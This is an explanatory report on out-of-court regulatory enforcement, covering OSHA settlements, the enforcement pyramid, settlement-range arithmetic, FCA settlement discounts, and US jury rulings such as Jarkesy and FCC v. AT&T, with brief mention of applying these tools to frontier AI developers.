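# Negotiated out-of-court enforcement by regulators: its record, its legitimacy and its use on frontier AI developers

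## What is out-of-court enforcement, and why do most cases settle?

In out-of-court enforcement, a regulator corrects or punishes a firm without a trial, either by imposing a sanction itself or by reaching an agreement with the firm. Workplace safety inspectors, bank supervisors, competition authorities and environmental agencies all rely on it. A penalty or order that the regulator imposes itself is called an administrative sanction, and the firm can usually challenge it in court afterwards. An agreement on terms that end the case is called a settlement. The two are linked in practice, because firms usually negotiate when they face the prospect of a sanction. Governments are now working out whether these tools can control frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of what is known about the tools comes from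 older industries.

Trials are rare even in ordinary litigation. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, puts the share of cases that end without one at about 90 percent in US state courts and over 99 percent in federal courts. Not all of those cases settled, because plaintiffs drop some and judges dismiss or transfer others. The figures also exclude the many disputes that parties settle before anyone files a lawsuit. They are only a rough guide here because they don't cover regulators' own proceedings.

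### One press in Wisconsin

Alliance Laundry Systems makes washing machines and dryers in Ripon, Wisconsin. On July 20, 2016, a 65-year-old employee there lost a fingertip in a hydraulic press that he was lowering to square up parts. The company then put the press back into use without adding a guard, according to the trade magazine American Coin-Op. For the second time in less than two months, inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found an amputation injury at the company and blamed poor guarding (OSHA 2016). On December 6, the agency proposed a penalty of $124,709 for one "willful" violation.

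A cited employer has 15 business days to comply, ask for an informal meeting with OSHA's area director, or contest the findings before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal (Plant Services, *OSHA cites powder coating company for repeated worker safety violations*). Alliance chose the meeting, and on December 28 its managers and union representatives discussed the press, the company's safety record and its plans for 2017 with the area director. In a settlement that no judge reviewed, OSHA agreed to cut the penalty by about half, to $63,354.50, and to change the violation's label from "willful" to "repeat". In return, Alliance promised 17 improvements, including hiring two more safety staff, mapping which of its machines needed guards, and moving 11 electrical disconnects from mezzanines down to the machines, where workers could cut the power more easily.

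Unlike Alliance, a plastics manufacturer in Dover, Ohio, fought its case. OSHA inspected its plant in April 2014 and cited it for leaving five lathes and two mills unguarded. A judge upheld the proposed $49,000 penalty in full. In a published 2020 decision, the Review Commission (OSHRC) threw out the part about the mills, downgraded the violation from willful to serious, and cut the penalty to $3,500. That 93 percent reduction was larger than Alliance's, but it took six years, and the hearing and appeal could easily have cost the company the $45,500 it saved. OSHA got a ruling about five lathes, but nothing comparable to the 17 improvements in Alliance's case.

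Bigger settlements give the regulator more control over how a firm is run, which a fine alone would not. Fuyao Glass America, which makes car windows in Moraine, Ohio, agreed to pay $399,999 after a worker lost a finger while replacing a furnace heating element. Under the deal described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026), Fuyao must hire a safety manager and 12 full-time safety professionals, who will cover every shift and have the authority to stop work. An outside auditor approved by OSHA will inspect the plant within four months and then every year. According to Plant Services' *Fuyao Glass America to pay nearly $400K after OSHA investigation*, the company must also send the annual audit reports to OSHA and meet the agency twice a year for two years.

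### The instruments

Alliance's deal was among the most informal kinds of settlement. Regulators and prosecutors have a range of instruments, whose names vary by country. The instruments can be compared by who decides, what part a court plays, and what happens to a firm that breaks the terms.

| Instrument | Who decides | A court's part | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator alone | None | Nothing directly, but the next step is likely to be harsher |
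| Administrative sanction | The regulator alone | Only if the firm challenges it or refuses to pay | Further penalties |
| Consent order | Regulator and firm agree; the regulator issues the order | None at the start; for a consent decree, a judge issues the order | Penalties for violating the order; for a decree, contempt of court |
| Enforceable undertaking | The firm promises; the regulator accepts | Only after a breach | Court orders to comply, give up gains or pay compensation |
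| Commitments (European Union) | The firm offers; the European Commission makes them binding | Only if someone challenges the decision | A fine of up to 10 percent of the firm's annual turnover |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutor and firm | The prosecutor files charges in court; the judge has little say over the terms | The prosecution goes ahead |

Categories of enforcement can overlap. *Should Agencies Enforce?* (Minzner, 2015) lists record penalties from several US financial agencies, including $200 million from Barclays to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2012 for manipulating interest rates. That was an administrative penalty, but also a settlement because Barclays agreed to pay it.

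Consent orders and consent decrees differ only in who issues them: the regulator issues an order, and a court issues a decree. A judge's approval is a weaker check on the deal than it sounds. The law professor Brandon Garrett reviews the American cases in *The Public Interest in Corporate Settlements*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup because the fine was small, the bank admitted nothing and no individual was held responsible. The appeals court reversed him, holding that a judge should mainly ask whether the decree is "procedurally proper". Judge Richard Leon rejected a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a prosecutor files criminal charges and then drops them if the firm complies with the terms for a set period. He objected partly because several of the employees involved still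 had their jobs. An appeals court reversed him too, stressing the government's discretion.

An enforceable undertaking is a firm's written promise to a regulator, which a court can enforce if the firm breaks it. Australia gave its competition regulator the power to accept undertakings in 1992, and Britain and New Zealand have since copied the idea. The legal scholar Marina Nehme compared how 18 Australian regulators use them. When a firm breaks its promise to the competition regulator, the regulator can ask a court to order the firm to comply, pay back what it gained, compensate victims, or do anything else the judge thinks appropriate. Parliament has barred the federal workplace safety regulator from accepting an undertaking for a "category 1" offense, the most serious kind. Outsiders have rarely asked a court to review a regulator's decision to accept or refuse an undertaking, and Nehme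 notes that those who did ask lost.

Commitments are the European Union's version of a negotiated settlement. Under its main antitrust law, Regulation 1/2003, a firm under investigation offers promises, and the European Commission can make them binding without finding that the firm broke the law. The Commission can fine a firm that breaks these promises. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million because the company had stopped showing some Windows users the choice of web browsers that it had promised them.

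Arguably, these instruments differ most in how much the regulator must prove if the firm doesn't comply. If a firm ignores a warning, the regulator must build its case from scratch, but if it breaks a commitment or an undertaking, the regulator need only prove that breach.

### The enforcement pyramid

OSHA could offer Alliance a discount because the company knew the threat behind the offer. The best-known account of how that threat works is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which pictures a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base. If it fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its license, and at the tip permanently revokes the license. The size of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it. The layers differ between industries, and Ayres and Braithwaite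 care more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular layers.

Most activity at the base of the enforcement pyramid is already negotiation. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) cites extensive research on how inspectors bargain over compliance on site.

Braithwaite, a criminologist, spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and came to think that business people have mixed motives. Some obey the law only when it pays, but most obey it most of the time because it is the law, and the same manager can be driven by profit one month and by conscience the next. A regulator that punishes everybody insults the conscientious, teaches the industry to resist, and spends money on litigation that could have gone to inspections. A regulator that only ever persuades is easily exploited by those who obey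 only when it pays. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that John Scholz had already applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates first, punishes when the firm cheats, and forgives as soon as the firm complies again.

To punish in proportion, a regulator needs a range of sanctions. A regulator with only one very severe sanction can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air. The public would not accept that for anything short of an outrageous offense, and the station knows this, so the threat is empty for lesser offenses. (Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to juries that acquit rapists when the only sentence is death.) If the regulator also has a ladder of smaller sanctions, it can answer each act of defiance with one it could plausibly impose. The most severe sanction still matters,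 because firms take each smaller one more seriously when a harsher one could follow. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction is, the more regulation will happen through persuasion at the bottom of the ladder, provided that firms believe the regulator would climb that far.

That proviso matters because a rational firm may do better by holding out, even when complying would be worthwhile. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed this in a 1985 model, in which bargaining at least postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this, and answer that holding out must itself raise the penalty. In practice it sometimes does. A worker at All FAB Precision Sheetmetal in San Jose lost a finger in June 2024, and California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, issued $43,500 in penalties. Twelve months later another worker lost a finger, in a press brake without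 its guard. Cal/OSHA (2026) issued $212,850 in penalties and referred the case to its Bureau of Investigations. All FAB has appealed.

Other firms seem to have learned that regulators escalate slowly. One case before the OSHRC involved an employer called Midvale, which OSHA inspected five times in about four years. Each of the first four inspections ended in citations and then a settlement, and the fifth ended in new citations with $201,212 in proposed penalties. Allied Powder Coating finalized a formal settlement in December 2024. Inspectors returned in April 2026 after it failed to document that it had fixed the hazards, and OSHA has now proposed $1,640,888 in penalties, as Plant Services reports. Fuyao had also faced penalties before, as shown by the U.S. Department of Labor's press releases *Fuyao America Glass racks up $227K in OSHA penalties*, from 2016, and *Fuyao Glass America Inc.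 Faces $724,380 in Federal Penalties*, from 2019. These cases reveal little about how often settlements fail, because firms that settle once and then comply don't make the news.

The general evidence for the pyramid is thinner than its fame suggests. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they behaved, and found a cluster with huge powers that they hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent heavily on it. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but they concede that the data cannot show whether the agencies achieved their goals. The agencies may have rarely used their powers because the industry obeyed or because they had lost the nerve, and the statistics would look the same in either case.

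Ayres and Braithwaite also name two kinds of firm for which starting with persuasion fails. One is the firm that will never deal with the regulator again, such as a one-off customs cheat, and so has nothing to gain from cooperating. The other is the firm run by the rare manager who would rather go out of business than take orders, and the regulator needs the power to close it down. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite still argues that the visible capacity to escalate motivates cooperation at the base, though he has since added rewards for good performers alongside the sanctions.

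### The bargaining range

The enforcement pyramid explains why a firm negotiates. The amount it will agree to pay is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which economists modelled for private lawsuits. Their model also applies to regulators, though imperfectly.

Suppose a regulator is seeking a $10 million fine, and both sides think the regulator has a 60% chance of winning at trial. A trial would cost the firm $2 million and the regulator $1 million, whoever wins.

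- The firm expects to lose 0.6 × 10 = $6 million in fines, plus $2 million in costs. It will pay anything up to **$8 million** to avoid the trial.
- The regulator expects to win the same $6 million, less $1 million in costs. It will accept anything above **$5 million**.

Any settlement between $5 million and $8 million leaves both sides better off than a trial would. In general, if *F* is the fine, *p* the chance that the regulator wins, *C* the firm's trial cost and *R* the regulator's, the range runs from *pF* − *R* to *pF* + *C*. Its width is *C* + *R*, here $3 million, which is what the two sides would together spend on a trial. So as long as they agree about the odds, there is always a settlement that both prefer to a trial, which is how the model explains why most cases settle. The model doesn't predict where in the range they settle, which depends on who bargains better.

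If the regulator's chance of winning falls to 0.3, perhaps because the law is vague or the key witness has gone, its minimum drops to 3 − 1 = $2 million and the firm's maximum to 3 + 2 = $5 million. The range is as wide as before, so the case will settle just as readily, but the most the firm will now pay is the least the regulator would have taken earlier. A high settlement rate therefore doesn't show that a regulator is strong, because a weak one can settle just as easily for less money.

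In principle, a bigger fine can make up for worse odds. At a 0.3 chance of winning, a $20 million fine restores the settlement range of $5 million to $8 million. In practice, raising *F* can lower *p*, because judges and politicians resist drastic penalties, which is also why the broadcasting regulator was stuck. The odds can also be too low for a threat of trial to work. At a 0.1 chance of winning $10 million, the regulator expects to gain $1 million from a trial that costs it $1 million, so it has no financial reason to go to court. Shavell assumes that a defendant who faces such a threat refuses to pay.

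In this model, cases usually go to trial because the two sides disagree about the odds. If the regulator puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and the firm puts it at 0.2, the regulator wants at least $5 million and the firm will pay at most $4 million. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once the regulator's estimate exceeds the firm's by more than 0.3, which is the combined trial cost divided by the fine. A similar disagreement may be behind a case against ACC Foods in New Jersey. OSHA found unguarded machinery there in September 2025, found it still unguarded in April 2026, and proposed $342,265 in penalties. The company is contesting the case before the Review Commission, according to Plant Services' *OSHA cites New Jersey food manufacturer for repeatedly exposing workers to hazards*. Outsiders cannot see either side's estimate, and the two may yet settle.

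Settlement can weaken deterrence, since firms settle because it costs them less than a trial. But Shavell points out that it can also strengthen deterrence by making more cases worth bringing. Suppose a victim would win $100,000 at trial, after spending $45,000 to prepare the case and another $60,000 on the trial itself, and the injurer's own trial costs would be $65,000. If trial were the only option, the victim would have to spend $45,000 on preparation to net $40,000 from the trial, and so would not sue. The injurer, knowing this, would take no care. If they can settle for, say, $90,000, the case is worth bringing and the injurer has a reason to be careful. But a trial would have cost the injurer $165,000, so settlement weakens the incentive to take care when the victim would have sued anyway.

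A regulator on a small budget is in roughly the victim's position. Settling lets it open cases that it could never afford to try, in exchange for accepting a discount on each. Unlike the victim, though, a regulator often has to hand the fine to the treasury while paying for the trial out of its own budget. It may therefore care far more about its $1 million in costs than about the last million of the fine, and settle for less than the arithmetic implies.

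### What is missing from the model

Minzner describes a "silo effect" in which an agency controls only the direct consequences of its own case, while the firm weighs every consequence, including later lawsuits and action by other regulators. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a defeat at trial would also expose the firm to $4 million in private claims, and that a settlement with no admission would avoid them. With a 0.6 chance of losing, the firm would now pay up to 0.6 × 14 + 2 = $10.4 million to settle, which is more than the entire fine. A regulator that considers only its own $10 million could settle for $6 million or $7 million without learning that the firm would have paid more.

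The model leaves out the people who hold those private claims, as well as workers and customers who have no claim but will live with the terms. Union representatives took part in the Ripon negotiations, but the model doesn't require that. A trial also benefits people outside the case by producing a public finding about what happened and a precedent. Any manufacturer with a computer-controlled lathe can read the Dover decision and learn something about what the law requires, whereas no tribunal ever ruled on what guarding the Alliance press needed.

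Concern for reputation can make a firm more willing to settle and a regulator more willing to go to trial. When Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through scandals, they found that few of the companies had suffered much financially but that the executives minded the bad publicity intensely. A firm like that may pay far more than the case is worth to settle it quietly. A regulator that tries one case at a loss might persuade twenty other firms that it is willing to go to court, which would raise what all of them will pay. The single-case model cannot capture that effect. It also leaves out delay, which can change what each side will accept.

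So a deal can suit both parties and still be bad for everyone else. In the first example, $5.1 million and $7.9 million both count as successful bargains. A regulator might settle near the bottom of the range because it is short of money, because its lawyers are outmatched, or because of capture, in which firms use their influence to steer their regulator away from the public interest and towards their own interests. Power is legitimate when it is lawful, fairly used, open to challenge and answerable to the public, so a regulator that settles near the top can still face a complaint about legitimacy if it struck the bargain in private and no outsider could contest it.

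## How is a settlement reached, and what can the regulator do if a firm refuses?

Before the two sides can negotiate a penalty, the regulator has to find out what happened and tell the firm what it is accused of, and the rules for those steps affect what each side will accept. A typical case has eight stages: a request for information, an investigation, a notice of the alleged breaches, negotiation, approval, publication, monitoring and, if the firm breaks the agreement, a response. OSHA can go from notice to signed settlement in three weeks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and financial markets, can take years just to propose a penalty.

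### Gathering the evidence

In a workplace safety case, an inspector can see much of the evidence by visiting the plant. The inspector discusses each apparent violation and possible fixes with the employer, then reports to the area director, who decides whether to issue a citation.

The evidence of financial misconduct is mostly in emails and trading records, so the FCA has to ask for them. It can compel firms to produce documents and people to answer questions in an interview, and it can require a report from an outside expert. Under the FCA's *Enforcement Guide* (2025), investigators normally use these powers even when a firm would cooperate anyway, and anyone who defies them risks a fine or prison for contempt of court. For a complex request, the FCA may send a draft first and allow about three business days for comments on whether the deadline is practical. After that, it rarely grants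 extensions. The firm usually learns at the start why the FCA is investigating and gets a progress update at least every quarter.

These powers also affect whether the two sides settle. In the economists' model, cases go to trial when the sides disagree about the likely outcome, and a firm usually knows far more about its own conduct than the regulator does. Once both have read the same emails, their estimates should move closer together. The settlement amount can then rise or fall, since the regulator may learn from the emails that its case is weaker than it thought.

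### The notice and the deadline

In a citation, OSHA describes the alleged violation, sets a date for fixing it and proposes a penalty. Even an employer that plans to contest the citation must post it near the hazard, where workers can see it, for three working days or until the hazard is gone, whichever is longer.

If the employer does not respond within 15 working days, the citation becomes final and no court can review it, according to OSHA (2024). Any informal conference with the area director must take place within those 15 days and does not extend them. Workers' representatives have a right to take part. If the employer objects to their presence, OSHA may hold separate meetings, but it cannot leave them out.

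At that conference, OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* allows the area director to move the repair date, change a violation's label, cut the penalty, or withdraw an item if the evidence justifies it. For a lower penalty or a milder label, the employer has to show that it has fixed the violations or has committed to fix them on time, and that it is improving its safety program, for instance by hiring a consultant. Both sides must sign before the 15 days run out, with the area director signing last. If the employer returns the agreement with substantial changes, OSHA treats it as a notice of contest. Once an employer contests, the area director's offer lapses and the case passes to the Labor Department's lawyers. They can still settle it, but negotiations start over. Area directors cannot informally settle the most serious cases, which OSHA calls "egregious".

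The FCA starts its settlement period, called stage 1, much later, once it understands the breach well enough to judge the right penalty. It aims to warn the firm 28 days ahead, so that the right people are available, and may offer a preliminary meeting at which the firm can point out factual errors. It then sends a letter describing the misconduct, the key evidence and the proposed sanction. The firm normally has 28 days from that letter to reach a deal, and the FCA extends the period only in exceptional circumstances. If both sides agree beforehand, neither may later use what the other conceded in the talks.

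### One discounted penalty

Under the FCA's *DEPP 6.7 Discount for early settlement*, part of the agency's penalties manual, a firm that settles during stage 1 gets 30 percent off its penalty, while a firm that settles later gets no discount. The discount doesn't apply to any part of the penalty that takes back profit from the misconduct, or to compensation owed to customers.

Suppose a firm made £4 million by mis-selling a product. The FCA first takes back that £4 million. It then sets a punitive amount based on how serious the breach was, and adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors and for deterrence. If the result is £20 million, the total is £24 million.

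- If the firm settles in stage 1, the discount is 30 percent of £20 million, or £6 million. It pays 14 + 4 = **£18 million**.
- If it settles later, it pays the full **£24 million**.

The real discount on the total is therefore 25 percent, and it would shrink further if profit made up more of the penalty.

Suppose that contesting the case would cost the firm £2 million, and that it would owe no penalty if it won. If *p* is the FCA's chance of winning, contesting costs the firm 24*p* + 2 on average, in millions of pounds. That is more than the £18 million settlement whenever *p* is above about 0.67. Without the discount, the firm would settle only if *p* were above about 0.92. The discount therefore changes the decision for a firm that puts the FCA's chances between 67 and 92 percent. This calculation is simplified, because a tribunal can agree that the firm broke the rules and still reduce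 the penalty.

Until March 2017, a firm that missed stage 1 could still get 20 percent off during the next stage and 10 percent off after that. On that scale, the firm in the example would have paid £20 million in the second stage, so missing stage 1 would have cost it £2 million, compared with £6 million today. The FCA's web page *Settlement in enforcement cases* still shows the old scale, but the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) confirm that there is now no discount after stage 1. In June 2026 the FCA proposed several changes to its penalty policy, but none to the discount.

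The abrupt cutoff matters because a firm gets the discount partly for deciding early, with less information than it would have had a few months later. A firm that receives a formal warning notice is entitled to the material the FCA relied on, and to material that might undermine the decision. A firm that settles at stage 1 may have to give up that right.

A firm that accepts only part of the FCA's case can sign a "focused resolution agreement", which settles certain points and leaves the rest in dispute. If it agrees in stage 1 to all the facts and to the breaches, it keeps the full 30 percent discount and can still argue that the penalty is too high. If it agrees only to the facts, it gets between 15 and 30 percent. This seems sensible, since a firm with a good argument about the amount would otherwise have to choose between making it and keeping the discount.

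OSHA has no fixed discount. Alliance Laundry got a 49 percent reduction in its penalty, but an area director could have offered more or less. The FCA's approach is more predictable and depends less on how well a firm's lawyers negotiate, while OSHA's lets the area director offer a larger reduction in exchange for repairs.

### Approval and publication

An OSHA area director can negotiate and sign an informal settlement without anyone else's approval. At the FCA, two senior officials must approve a settlement, one of them a director or higher. Neither may have been directly involved in establishing the evidence, and at least one must come from outside the enforcement division. They can reject the deal and send both sides back to negotiate, according to the FCA's *DEPP 5 Settlement decision procedure*. They may also take part in the negotiations themselves, so the separation isn't complete.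 The FCA's June consultation, *CP26/19* (2026), would loosen it a little more. In cases that the FCA's market monitoring staff refer for investigation, both officials could come from the combined enforcement and market oversight division, as long as one is from market oversight. The FCA argues that those cases need someone who understands the subject.

FCA settlements become public. The agency issues the same formal notices as in a contested case, and the final one records that the firm settled and how large the discount was. The firm typically agrees not to dispute the findings, and gives up its right to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, the independent court that hears challenges to FCA decisions. Some American agencies let firms settle without admitting anything. The FCA keeps most ongoing investigations confidential, but a 2025 policy lets it name suspects in limited circumstances,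 mainly when someone appears to be doing regulated business without permission (FCA's *PS25/5*).

An OSHA employer must post any changes to its citation, and workers' representatives get a copy of the agreement.

### The usual terms

Most settlements combine some of the same six terms. The examples below come from the OSHA deals with Alliance and Fuyao.

| Term | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
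| Payment | Punishes the firm and removes any profit from the breach | Alliance's halved penalty |
| Repairs | Remove the hazard, or make up the harm to victims | Alliance's relocated electrical disconnects |
| Outside monitor | Checks the firm's work with expertise that the regulator may lack | Fuyao's outside auditor |
| Reporting | Tells the regulator about problems without a new investigation | Fuyao's audit reports to OSHA |
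| Duration | Gives the repairs time to become routine, and the firm an end date | Fuyao's two years of meetings with OSHA |
| Release | Assures the firm that the regulator won't reopen the same matter | The citation is closed, and the employer gives up its right to contest it |

The release is often what the firm wants most, and its scope needs careful drafting. A firm may pay and still face a second case about the same conduct if the release is too narrow, and the regulator may give up claims over breaches it hasn't discovered if the release is too broad. A release from one agency also doesn't stop other agencies or injured people from suing. This is the gap Minzner described between the regulator's view and the firm's.

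A settlement can also cover sites other than the one where the inspector found the problem. Under an OSHA corporate-wide settlement agreement, an employer formally accepts that a hazard exists and promises to find and fix it at every workplace it controls. Otherwise, an inspector would have to visit each site and issue a citation there.

### Monitoring and breach

An employer cited by OSHA must certify, in a letter signed by a manager, that it has fixed the violation. For serious violations it must also send proof, such as dated photographs. If it needs more time, it must apply no later than one working day after the deadline and explain how it is protecting workers in the meantime. Workers then have 10 working days to object. OSHA may also send an inspector back.

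If that inspector finds that the employer never fixed the hazard, OSHA can penalize it for failure to abate, and the penalty can grow with each day of delay. If the employer fixed the hazard but later let it return, OSHA can treat the new violation as a repeat. A violation counts as a repeat if the employer has had a final order for a substantially similar one in the past five years, and a settled citation counts as a final order. A firm that settles to save money therefore faces a higher penalty if it commits a similar violation within those five years.

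Alliance promised to hire two more safety staff, which no OSHA standard requires. To make a promise like that enforceable, OSHA's manual requires a clause that amends the original citation so that meeting the full terms of the settlement counts as part of correcting the violation. If the company fails to hire the staff, OSHA can treat this as an uncorrected violation without having to show that the missing staff made the plant more dangerous.

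The FCA can recover an unpaid penalty in court as a debt. A previous sanction can also increase the penalty if the firm breaks the rules again.

### When the firm says no

What the regulator can do if a firm refuses to settle is its fallback power. OSHA's is weaker than it looks. Contesting a citation in good faith suspends the employer's duty to pay, and also its duty to fix the hazard, until the case is over. An administrative law judge holds a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, the three members of the Review Commission can review the result, and a federal appeals court can review theirs. The Ohio plastics manufacturer's case took six years. OSHA describes its primary goal as correcting hazards rather than collecting penalties, so a contest delays the thing it wants most. That probably explains a good part of why area directors cut penalties so readily. (If a hazard threatens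 to kill someone at any moment, OSHA can ask a federal court for an immediate order.)

The rule is different for workers. They can contest a repair date they think is too far off, but their challenge does not suspend the employer's duty to start fixing the hazard.

If a firm refuses to settle with the FCA, the agency's staff take the case to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, which hears the firm's arguments and decides whether to impose the penalty. A firm that still disagrees can go to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the evidence from scratch. The firm can also skip the committee and go straight to the tribunal. The FCA can't collect the penalty while the case is pending.

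A person who challenges an FCA decision in the Upper Tribunal can get a lower penalty even if they lose on the main point. Farrer & Co's *Enforcement and litigation update* reports that the Tribunal agreed with the FCA that two former Metro Bank executives had been knowingly concerned in the bank's breach of the stock exchange listing rules, but cut their penalties. In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Tribunal upheld the former Barclays chief executive's ban from senior jobs in finance but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. The FCA is now rewriting its rules on how to count an individual's income to match that decision and another from the same year.

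### The American jury

The US Constitution limits agencies' power to impose penalties themselves when a firm refuses to settle. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil suits of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear, but for decades it was unclear how far this restricted agency penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the amendment restricts such penalties substantially. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court ruled that he was entitled to a jury.

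The Court reasoned that the amendment covered the case because money penalties punish, which was the business of common-law courts, and because securities fraud closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud. It declined to apply an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as taxes, immigration and patents that the government has historically decided without a jury. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

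OSHA's penalties could be among them. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed these penalties without a jury because workplace safety standards were a new kind of duty with no common-law equivalent. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges the constitutionality of OSHA's in-house enforcement process* describes a pending lawsuit that seeks to end this arrangement. The foundation represents the challenger, but it concedes that *Jarkesy* criticized *Atlas Roofing* without overturning it. Since *Jarkesy*, appeals courts have generally accepted that penalties raise the jury question and have argued over the exception. Some ask whether Congress repackaged an old common-law claim or created something new, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy*. OSHA's system does well on that test, so it looks safe for now.

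The next big case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. In 2018 journalists revealed that outsiders were abusing customers' phone location data. The big carriers had contracts with companies that collected and resold the data. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers paid, then argued in three appeals courts that the fines were unconstitutional after *Jarkesy*. AT&T won and the others lost.

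On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the orders were lawful because they didn't oblige anyone to pay. The SEC could collect its penalties by taking money from people's wages, but the FCC can't. If a carrier ignores the order, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and must then prove the whole case to a jury as though the FCC had never decided anything. Until it wins, no interest builds up, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the carrier in other proceedings. The Seventh Amendment requires a jury before the government makes a final decision on someone's legal obligations, and an FCC order doesn't do that. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail.

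The carriers also argued that the choice was unfair in practice, because a company that wanted a jury had to defy its main regulator and then wait for a chance to clear its name in a lawsuit that might never come. A company that paid could appeal, but without a jury and before judges who defer to the FCC on the facts. The Court answered that criminal defendants routinely face a harder choice when they decide whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because the carriers had honestly believed they had to pay. He would have returned their money and let them choose again.

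Lawyers disagree about who won. *After FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a Yale Journal on Regulation post, calls *Jarkesy*'s promise "hollowed out" in its title, since an agency can once again investigate a company, find it liable and announce a penalty before a jury is involved. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also calls the ruling a victory for the FCC, but notes that the orders now have little legal effect. These views can both be right, because the FCC kept its procedure but lost the widespread belief that companies had to obey the result.

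### The European rule

Europe has no equivalent of the Seventh Amendment, and its regulators can impose binding fines. The European Convention on Human Rights limits this power by guaranteeing a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and a regulator that investigates, accuses and then decides does not qualify as one.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with that problem in *Menarini v. Italy* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a drug and diagnostics company, €6 million for fixing prices and dividing up the market for diabetes tests. The Court held that a fine so severe was criminal in nature under the Convention, so the full guarantees applied. But it allowed a regulator to impose such a fine first, as long as the firm could then challenge it in a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning one able to examine the facts as well as the law and to overturn the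 decision in every respect. The Court found that the Italian courts had met this standard, and Menarini lost.

The weak point is how full the review has to be. Italian judges were not supposed to replace the authority's technical judgments with their own, and one judge in Strasbourg dissented because he thought their review had fallen short. A court that defers to the regulator on the hard economic questions may formally satisfy the rule while leaving the regulator's view largely intact.

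Other European systems give judges clearer powers. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the European Commission's fines, including those on AI providers. The UK's Upper Tribunal can decide for itself what penalty is right.

### How the rules change the price

The American and European rules lead to different bargains mainly because they differ in what happens when a firm does nothing.

| Penalty | What a firm owes if it does nothing | Who has to act next | Does the firm pay while a challenge is pending? |
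|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, for fraud | Nothing | The SEC, by suing before a jury | No |
| FCC | Nothing | The Justice Department, by suing before a jury | No, and no interest builds up |
| OSHA | The full penalty after 15 working days | The firm, by contesting | No, and repairs can wait too |
| FCA | The full penalty once the time to challenge it has passed | The firm, by going to the Tribunal | No |
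| European Commission | The full fine | The firm, by appealing | Yes, or it provides a bank guarantee |

In the earlier example, the two sides could settle a case over a $10 million fine for anything between $5 million and $8 million, assuming that refusing to settle always leads to a trial. Suppose instead that the firm faces an FCC order and both sides think there is only a 50 percent chance that the Justice Department will sue. Refusing now costs the firm an average of 0.5 × $8 million = $4 million, and the regulator's side can expect 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million. The settlement range drops to between $2.5 million and $4 million, although the conduct, the evidence and the jury are the same. A firm that expects the lawsuit to take several years will offer even less.

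In a European Commission case, a firm that does nothing loses $10 million for certain. If it appeals at the same odds and cost as before, it expects to lose $8 million, so that is still the most it will pay to settle. It also has to pay the fine or buy a guarantee during the appeal, which makes delay less attractive.

The 50 percent figure is made up, and nobody can yet estimate the real one. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court opinion on FCC penalties elevates the importance of DOJ's enforcement*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the Justice Department has not issued a formal policy on when it will sue. The Department has to weigh each FCC case against its other priorities, and might decline to pursue a strong one. The SEC avoids this problem because it can bring its own lawsuits, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could give other agencies the same power. The Service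 also expects some companies to stop paying voluntarily now that they know the orders don't bind them. The effect could reach other regulators, since one brief in the case lists at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures, including one for hydropower dams.

A carrier has other reasons to settle. It needs the FCC's goodwill for years to come, and an official finding that it mishandled customers' data is bad publicity whether or not it pays. If the firm in the example values the lost goodwill and bad publicity at $3 million, refusing costs it $7 million rather than $4 million, and the FCC regains most of its lost leverage. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the agency can also wear companies down with long investigations, and that many will settle to end them. It advises companies that won't settle to treat the FCC's proceedings as the first phase of a lawsuit and to preserve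 evidence broadly, since a jury might care about different things than the agency does.

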